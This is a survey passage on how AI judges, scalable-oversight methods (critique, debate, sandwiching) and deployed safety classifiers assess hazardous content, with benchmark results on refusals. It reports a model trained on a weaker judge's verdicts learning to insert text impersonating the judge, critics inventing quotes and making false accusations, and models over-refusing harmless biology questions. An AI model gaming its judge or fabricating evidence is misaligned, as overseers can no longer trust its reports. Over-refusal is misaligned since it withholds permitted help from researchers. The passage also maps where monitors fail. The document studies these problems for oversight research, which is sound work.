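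No published study appears to have tested a filtered or unlearned model on grading hazardous answers, so nobody knows how large the trade-off is. Researchers could start with the filtered and unfiltered models released by O'Brien and colleagues, which are otherwise nearly identical. They could give both models pairs of biology protocols, one correct and one with a planted mistake, and measure how much worse the filtered model does at telling them apart, with and without a reference answer. The protocols would need to be harmless. The test format would also need to be simple because the models weren't trained as chat assistants.

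Developers may be able to avoid the trade-off by keeping two versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to store knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in separate parts of a model that the developer can keep or remove. In tests on an 800-million-parameter model, removing a part worked about as well as filtering the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods can produce one model with a dangerous capability, for trusted users, and another without it.

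A developer could use the complete version as the judge and release the reduced one. The judge would know more than the author, including about details the author got from a document or the user. But the developer would have to protect the judge from theft and misuse, since it would contain the knowledge removed from the public model.

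## Experiments on helping weak judges assess stronger models

A developer can't always find a judge that knows more than the model being assessed. Scalable oversight researchers look for methods that let a weaker judge, human or machine, reliably assess a more capable system. In many of these methods, the stronger model helps the judge by answering its questions, criticizing an answer or arguing against a copy of itself.

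### The case that evaluation is easier

These methods are based on the assumption that checking work often takes less ability than producing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives an example in which a model answers that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629. Redoing the sum to check it is no easier than doing it the first time. But if a critic says that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4, a reader only has to add 5 and 9 and see that nothing carries in from the ten-thousands column.

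A criticism can therefore be easier to check than the answer it criticizes. If it isn't, another model can criticize the criticism, and so on until the disagreement comes down to a point the judge can settle. A critic needs to expose only one failed step, while an author defending a bad procedure has to make every step look sound. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at finding flaws in their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. If this holds for technical work, the help for a weak judge could keep pace with the difficulty of its job.

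The objection is that a judge may be unable to check even a short claim. Most adults can add 5 and 9, but confirming a critic's claim that benzoic acid stays dissolved in cold ethanol takes chemistry knowledge that the judge lacks. Splitting the claim into smaller ones doesn't help, because somebody still has to measure the solubility or look it up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the related point that in AI research, splitting a hard judgment into parts helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and that experts may still disagree about some parts.

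A judge that can't check a claim may rely on how convincing it sounds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own view, language models were as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. Arguments for falsehoods were less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth.

### Sandwiching

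Researchers can measure whether a weak judge has succeeded only if someone knows the answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight on tasks where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, an approach called sandwiching. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then assess how well the non-experts did.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using known answers in place of the experts. Five people answered 100 MMLU exam questions with help from an often unreliable chatbot, and another 100 without it. Five others did the same with questions on stories of about 5,000 words, but had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

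| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts or unhurried readers | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, but on the exam questions they still scored well below the estimate for experts. The results exclude one person from each group who did far better than the others without help and so didn't count as a non-expert.

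The participants found ways to check the model without much subject knowledge. To expose inconsistencies, they asked it to define terms before asking for an answer, or started a fresh conversation for each option and asked whether it was true. These checks can't catch a model that is consistently and plausibly wrong. The group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and it was wrong on about 16 of those 84. A harm judge that questioned a model in this way could become just as sure that a solvent works when it doesn't.

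Another option is to give non-experts something easier to judge. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise guide a model as it writes the requirements for a program, because they lack the skills to review the finished code. A harm judge can't substitute an easier task in this way, because whether a procedure works depends on its technical details.

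### Lacking the text and lacking the skill

The two groups in the sandwiching experiment had different handicaps. The people answering story questions could read well but had no time to find the relevant passage. They often asked the model for a quote and then searched the story for it. The people answering exam questions didn't know the subject, and a quote from the question would have given them no new information because they could already see all of it.

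A harm judge can usually read the text it is assessing but lacks the domain knowledge to understand its significance. For example, it may have a handout about ethanol without knowing what ethanol does. Experiments that hide a text from an otherwise capable judge are therefore weak evidence about whether assistance would help a harm judge.

However, a judge with access to reference material can make up for some gaps in its knowledge. A judge that never learned how much benzoic acid dissolves in ethanol could read the amount from a solubility table. It would have to know to look up solubility, but an assistant could point that out.

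### Critique

Saunders and colleagues tested the simplest kind of assistance, showing people criticisms from a model trained to write them. Participants read a passage, a question about it and an answer, then wrote down the answer's flaws. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. When the answer was deliberately misleading, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

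In one example, a story about a hardworking king ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". The answer describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critic points out that it is a video game. Anyone with the story can confirm this in seconds. The people in this experiment had the text and could understand it, so the critic mainly helped them notice what they had missed. The same help would be useful to a harm judge that knows which solvent is right but doesn't notice when an answer uses the wrong one. Models often miss such errors in problems they can solve.

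The researchers saw no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model acting as a critic might therefore correctly suspect that a chemical procedure is flawed but be unable to tell the judge why.

### Debate with a hidden text

Debate gives the judge two opposing advocates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that an honest debater could expose a dishonest one to a judge less capable than either. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested it as follows:

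1. The researchers took a question about a science-fiction story, with one right and one wrong answer.
2. They assigned each answer to a copy of the same language model. Both copies could read the story.
3. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. They could quote the story, and software marked a quote as verified if it matched the text.
4. A judge who couldn't see the story read the debate and chose an answer.
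5. The researchers scored the judge against the known answer. Language-model judges saw each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, to offset any preference for the first or second speaker.

For comparison, they used consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
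|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate when the researchers made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants became more persuasive, because nobody contradicted the consultants who argued for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

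These gains are large, but the judges lacked only access to the story. They were capable readers, and the verified quotes gave them passages from it that they could trust and understand.

### Debate with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both handicaps in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In most of the others, which they called closed tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. The closed tasks covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPQA's graduate-level science questions appeared both with and without a hidden article.

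Debate beat consultancy throughout, but comparing debate with a judge answering the question alone is more informative. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article worked better than debate.

On the closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than without it. Most of the benefit seen with hidden texts disappeared when the judge lacked skill.

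The researchers also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it judged correct. It was right on 84% of the closed questions, but the judges were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. A harm judge deciding whether a procedure works would therefore accept fewer procedures that fail and reject more that work.

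### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used newer models to study judges that lack skill. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct.

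The table compares the judge's macro-F1 with and without the critic. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved by stronger model | Solved by judge | Gain from critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 7 to 14, depending on prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1 (not significant) |
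| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 16 |

The Gemini result is the best evidence here that a judge can assess work it couldn't do. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet the critic made it a much better judge. This is possible because each puzzle includes solved examples, so the judge can test a proposed rule against them. In the programming tasks, a critic could similarly give an input on which the program would fail.

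Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. This explanation is tentative because it rests on five pairs of models. As a judge without a critic, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. When it had a critic, it mostly summarized the critic's opinion and checked the solution in only 16% to 31%. The researchers also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single criticism.

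Critics can also keep a model from exploiting its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text impersonating the judge. By 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose.

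The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer with a critic trained to win the argument. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. But when the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its room to reason, the critic began inventing quotes from the solution and making false accusations in capital letters, which the judge often accepted. Giving the author a chance to reply offset part of the damage.

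Weak judges may do better if the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse.

### Judges who lack the facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a layperson judging unfamiliar biology. The 507 participants had no expertise in the subjects, which included mirror-image molecules, 3D-printed organs and lab-grown embryo models. Each chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

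Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it at about 50%. The improvement is encouraging, but the percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The participants lacked facts they could easily have understood. Unlike the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, they had no verified quotes they could use to check which debater had the facts right.

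The model judges already knew many of the answers, and the effects on them were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA and did not have domain experts check them.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about Covid-19 and the climate. Confidently wrong consultants sharply lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. Debate was more robust, though speaking order affected the result.

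### Debate over verdicts of harm

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies debate to judging harm. A critic argues that a response is unsafe, a defender challenges the critic, and a third model decides. The system was tested on 11,100 responses that people had rated for safety. With the small model Qwen3-14B in these roles, it reached a kappa of 0.73 against the human labels. GPT-4o without debate reached 0.76, but cost more than twice as much. An earlier system that also combined several judges reached 0.55 with Qwen3-14B.

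Debate can therefore help a cheap judge apply a safety rubric. But the raters scored how unsafe a response was, so the result doesn't show whether debate helps a judge recognize instructions that would fail.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether debate or critique helps judges decide if a hazardous procedure in biology or chemistry would work, or if a cyberattack would succeed. Elasky and colleagues took their programming tasks from ordinary coding contests. They also cite work by Engels and colleagues, who studied oversight in four games, including one about backdoors hidden in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

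### What a judge without chemistry would need

Suppose two models debate whether the ethanol handout would produce crystals. One says it would, because ethanol is a common solvent for this technique. The other says it wouldn't, because 35 ml of cold ethanol can hold about 7 g of benzoic acid and the flask contains only 1 g. The first replies that 35 ml can hold only 0.06 g. A judge who doesn't know chemistry can now understand the disagreement and compare the numbers, but still can't tell which debater is giving a false figure.

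A trusted solubility table would settle it, doing the job of the verified quotes in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and the debaters would point the judge to the right line. The judge would also need to check that the figure applied to the right substance, solvent and temperature, since 0.06 g is the correct figure for water. A reference answer could provide the same fact, but somebody would have to write one for every procedure, whereas one table covers thousands of substances. For a reaction that nobody has measured, there may be no source, and the judge would again have to choose the more convincing debater.

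The earlier example of an eight-step procedure shows how much depends on the critic's honesty. A judge that was right about each step 90% of the time had an AUC of only 0.69 for the whole procedure. Suppose an honest critic always points to the fatal step if there is one, and otherwise to a random step. If the judge assesses only that step, its AUC rises to 0.90.

But if the critic argues to win and can tell where the judge lacks knowledge, it can attack any step that the judge would wrongly reject. At least one such step appears in 57% of working procedures. The AUC then falls back to 0.69, the same as without a critic. A reply from the author could help, but only if it gave the judge something to check.

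### Refusals, leaks and scarce labels

Debates about real hazards also face practical obstacles. One side has to argue that a dangerous procedure would work, and many models would refuse. If only the other side argued, the debate would become consultancy, biased toward missing real hazards. Even a model that agrees to argue may do so poorly. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cautioned that honesty training might hamper debaters assigned the wrong answer, and suggested repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side, which avoids forcing it to lie but doesn't prevent it from refusing.

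The arguments could also be dangerous. A critic who explains that the ethanol handout fails because it should say "water" has corrected the recipe. The debate would then be more hazardous than the text under review, so a developer would have to keep it from users and restrict which staff could read it. This makes lay people a poor choice of judge for real hazards, although debate helped people more consistently than it helped models in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Telling the judge only which step is wrong would reveal less, but would also give the judge less to check.

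Finally, to tell whether debate helps, researchers need procedures whose correctness they already know. If debate raised a judge's accuracy from 60% to 75%, they would need roughly 150 procedures in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or fewer if the judge assessed the same procedures with and without debate. Jin and colleagues had expert scores for only 50 answers.

Experiments with harmless procedures would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take vetted recipes for ordinary chemicals, add a mistake to half of them that makes the recipe fail, and choose a judge that does no better than chance at telling them apart. They could then give the judge a single criticism of the recipe, a full debate, or a debate with a trusted table of chemical data. If only the debate with the table helped, that would suggest judges need a reliable source of facts more than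 better arguments.

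## How deployed safeguards supply expertise

A filter on a commercial chatbot has to decide within moments whether to block an answer, so there is no time to consult a chemist or hold a long debate. Developers therefore supply most of the expertise beforehand. They write down, often with help from specialists, which subjects and levels of detail are dangerous, and build models that apply this policy to each conversation.

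### Training a classifier on a written policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They start with a list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The training then has four steps:

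1. A model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests writes questions covering the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each question.
3. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and a pool of ordinary harmless text.
4. They train one classifier to assess users' questions and another to assess the chatbot's answers.

Suppose the policy restricted benzoic acid, and a user asked how to purify a gram of it. The first classifier would assess the question. If it let the question through, the second would score the answer after each word or part of a word the chatbot wrote, estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score passed a threshold, the system would stop the answer.

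In this method, the policy and the model that writes the examples supply the labels, so no chemist has to label each example. When asked for a harmful answer about benzoic acid, that model might write the ethanol recipe by mistake, and the classifier would learn to block it. Such mistakes matter little for a filter, but the classifier can learn what purification instructions look like without learning which ones work.

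The classifiers raised the share of real user traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced these extra refusals with a two-stage design. A classifier that needs very little computing power monitors the chatbot's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which considers the question and answer together. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they only use extra computing time. In an earlier version, it passed on about 10% of traffic.

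Both teams hired people to attack the filters, then graded the resulting answers against model-written rubrics to measure how much dangerous detail still got through. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that grading with such rubrics misses most mistakes, so a wrong answer can count as a leak and make the filter look worse than it is. A correct answer may not count at all if it uses a method the rubric doesn't list.

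### A taxonomy and a reasoning model

OpenAI used more direct expert input for ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology helped it work out which steps in making a biological weapon an AI system could assist with. It then sorted content into three main categories:

- weaponization, meaning help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use
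- high-risk dual use, meaning help that would make it meaningfully easier to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even for a purpose such as vaccine research
- low-risk dual use, meaning general explanations that wouldn't directly enable laboratory work

Suppose yogurt bacteria were dangerous and a user asked why their culture kept dying. A fast classifier would first check only whether the conversation was about biology. Since it is, a slower reasoning model would compare the chatbot's answer with the taxonomy. The system would let through a general explanation of fermentation as low-risk but block advice on the right temperature for this culture as high-risk. If the user kept trying, specialists in biological threats might review the user's account, and OpenAI could ban it.

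OpenAI tested the two stages separately. In the table, recall is the share of relevant items that the stage flagged, and precision is the share of flagged items that were relevant.

| Stage | What it looks for | Source of the labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | Synthetic | 96% | 74% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biological detail | Biology experts | 84% | 65% |

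The reasoning monitor's figures come from a deliberately hard test, which included successful attacks that an earlier version missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. Its recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher. The figures imply that for every 100 dangerous examples in the test, the monitor caught 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones. They don't show what share of harmless biology it flags, because that depends on how many harmless examples the test contained.

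Expert labels don't settle every case either. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy can conflict with expert assessments because experts don't fully agree about dual-use technology, so it leans toward blocking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer version that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, to make their errors less correlated. This should help when one layer misclassifies a text, but it won't help with a hazard missing from OpenAI's policy if both layers learned from that policy.

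### Why blocking takes less knowledge than measuring

These filters mostly don't have to judge whether the instructions would work, which is the hardest question for harm judges. If a policy forbids instructions for purifying benzoic acid, the filter has to recognize the compound and detect that the text explains how to purify it. It can block both the water and ethanol handouts, but a grader measuring uplift has to tell them apart.

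The filter needs less knowledge of chemistry because the people who wrote the policy have already decided that any such procedure is worth blocking. But the policy also blocks the college student who only wants to do the exercise. Allowing some of these requests takes more knowledge. If a rule permitted questions about solubility but blocked complete procedures, the filter would have to judge how much detail makes a procedure usable.

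When it released GPT-5, OpenAI argued that a simple choice between answering and refusing works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, because a model can often answer safely in general terms. OpenAI now trains its models to give as much help as its safety policy allows. This is better for researchers, but the model has to identify which details to leave out.

A filter with a low overall flag rate can still interrupt specialists often. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are about advanced biology or chemistry, and all of the filter's flags fall on those. If it flags 0.05% of all conversations, it would stop one in 20 of the specialists' conversations. Some of those flags would be correct, but a biologist could still have a conversation stopped every week.

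OpenAI's cybersecurity figures show how much safeguards can hinder legitimate work. Before fixing a flaw, security researchers often write a proof of concept, a small program that shows the flaw is real. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders. A better judge of code couldn't have closed that gap, because the same program can help a defender or an attacker. OpenAI instead relies on evidence about who is asking, and it runs a similar access scheme for biology researchers.

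### How models do on BioTIER

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has built a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology without refusing everything near it. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, first divided biology into three sets by risk, then divided each set into themes and each theme into specific methods or areas of knowledge. RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and researchers at MIT helped develop the taxonomy. Fifteen experts with doctorates then wrote 542 prompts, each of which had to win consensus approval over three rounds of review:

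- 249 on the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for all general users
- 149 on dual-use research, which models should answer only for verified researchers
- 144 on harmless biology, including general questions about sensitive subjects, which models should always answer

The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Three small language models voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for, but not on whether it was correct, so useless instructions counted against a model as much as working ones did.

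The table includes two OpenAI models that SecureBio tested separately, with results from the GPT-6 Astra system card.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

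Models that refuse more hazardous prompts tend to refuse more harmless ones too, but how many more varies a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many hazardous prompts as Sonnet 4.6 but answered at least ten percentage points more of the harmless ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of hazardous prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while its score on harmless prompts barely changed.

Most of the harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were borderline. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such refusals to poor judgment rather than blanket blocking, and suggests that a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge would reduce them. If so, experts can improve a filter most by specifying where hazardous detail begins.

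Anthropic seems to draw that line differently from other developers. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), its classifiers block only "a narrow class of potentially harmful information". Yet Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which mainly refused practical ones. BioTIER counts refusals by both the model and the filters around it, so the additional refusals may not come from the classifiers.

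A second test, *RefusalBench*, identifies nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts about biological research. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts run from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. But on BioTIER, Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of hazardous prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Differences in the prompts, the scoring or the service that ran the model could explain why the results conflict. Until somebody finds out which, a researcher choosing a model shouldn't rely on either test alone.

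Wording may account for some of the unnecessary refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports significant refusal rates on routine research tasks, and reports that refusals follow a request's wording more closely than the underlying biology. A judge that recognized dangerous topics but couldn't understand the science would behave this way.

### Knowing when to defer

A filter that lacks expertise could pass difficult texts to a more expert reviewer. OpenAI's topic classifier does this without having to estimate whether its own judgment is reliable. It detects biology, which is much easier than detecting dangerous biology, and passes on every conversation it flags.

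The reasoning monitor works without a specialist's input while the user waits. People review accounts later, mainly when automated systems have flagged them. If the monitor confidently classifies a dangerous answer as harmless, nothing in the conversation prompts anyone to review it. OpenAI also looks for failures through outside testers, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and social media, but these depend on someone noticing the problem.

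To defer well, the monitor would need to be less confident where it has less expertise. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, 5% of the texts it gives a 5% chance of being dangerous really are. But a monitor can be calibrated overall and still greatly underestimate the danger in one specialty. Suppose it gives 1,000 texts a 5% chance, and 50 of them are dangerous. Of the 900 texts on common topics, 20 are dangerous, and of the 100 from an obscure specialty, 30 are. The danger in that specialty is then 30%, six times the monitor's estimate, yet a rule that sent only texts rated above 10% to an expert would send none of them.

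Confidence and consistency can both mislead. In experiments described earlier, groups of non-experts were sometimes completely confident in wrong answers, and among four judges of chemistry answers, the most consistent one caught the fewest mistakes.

Developers could instead send a text to experts whenever several models disagree about it. BioTIER suggests that this would miss some important cases. One hazardous theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. When nearly all models make the same choice, there is too little disagreement to trigger expert review. BioTIER records the models' responses but not how they judged the risk, so they may have recognized the danger and answered anyway.

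A more dependable rule would use the monitor's measured competence. A developer could test the monitor on harmless questions from each specialty, such as virology or organic chemistry, and set a lower threshold for expert review in specialties where it does badly. Random checks of approved conversations would help less. If one in 10,000 approved conversations were dangerous, experts who read 1,000 of them would have only about a 10% chance of finding one.

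### Hazards missing from the policy

The published figures mostly measure how well a system recognizes hazards that someone had already identified. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on new attacks, which isn't the same as testing them on new hazards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's monitor on borderline conversations from real traffic, cases its investigators had found, and synthetic examples. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity helped validate the test. A hazard that none of these people had thought of would be missing from both the policy and the test, so high recall on the test is no evidence that the monitor would catch it.

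A broadly worded policy offers some protection against compounds that its writers had never heard of. For example, it could restrict purifying any compound with a certain dangerous property. But the judge would then need enough chemistry knowledge to work out that a compound had that property. If the policy instead listed compounds by name, such as benzoic acid, a classifier could learn to recognize the names without that knowledge.

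Developers could estimate how well a classifier handles unforeseen hazards by removing one theme from the policy and the training examples, training the classifier, and testing it on expert-written prompts from that theme. Repeating this for every theme would show whether the classifier had learned a general idea of danger or only the listed themes. The estimate would probably be too high, since a theme that experts have already identified is likely to resemble the others more than an unforeseen hazard would.

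Averages can hide failures even on listed hazards. The four most cautious models on BioTIER refused 94% to 96% of hazardous prompts overall, yet answered up to 83% of those in the anonymous theme. The percentages imply that the theme has only about a dozen prompts, too few to affect the averages much. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that developers report results for each category of biological risk, along with false alarms on harmless prompts. STREAM is a similar but fuller reporting standard for capability tests.

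Developers would also have to update these reports often. GPT-5.5 refused 67% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in its first run and 52% in July 2026, although the prompts and grading had not changed.
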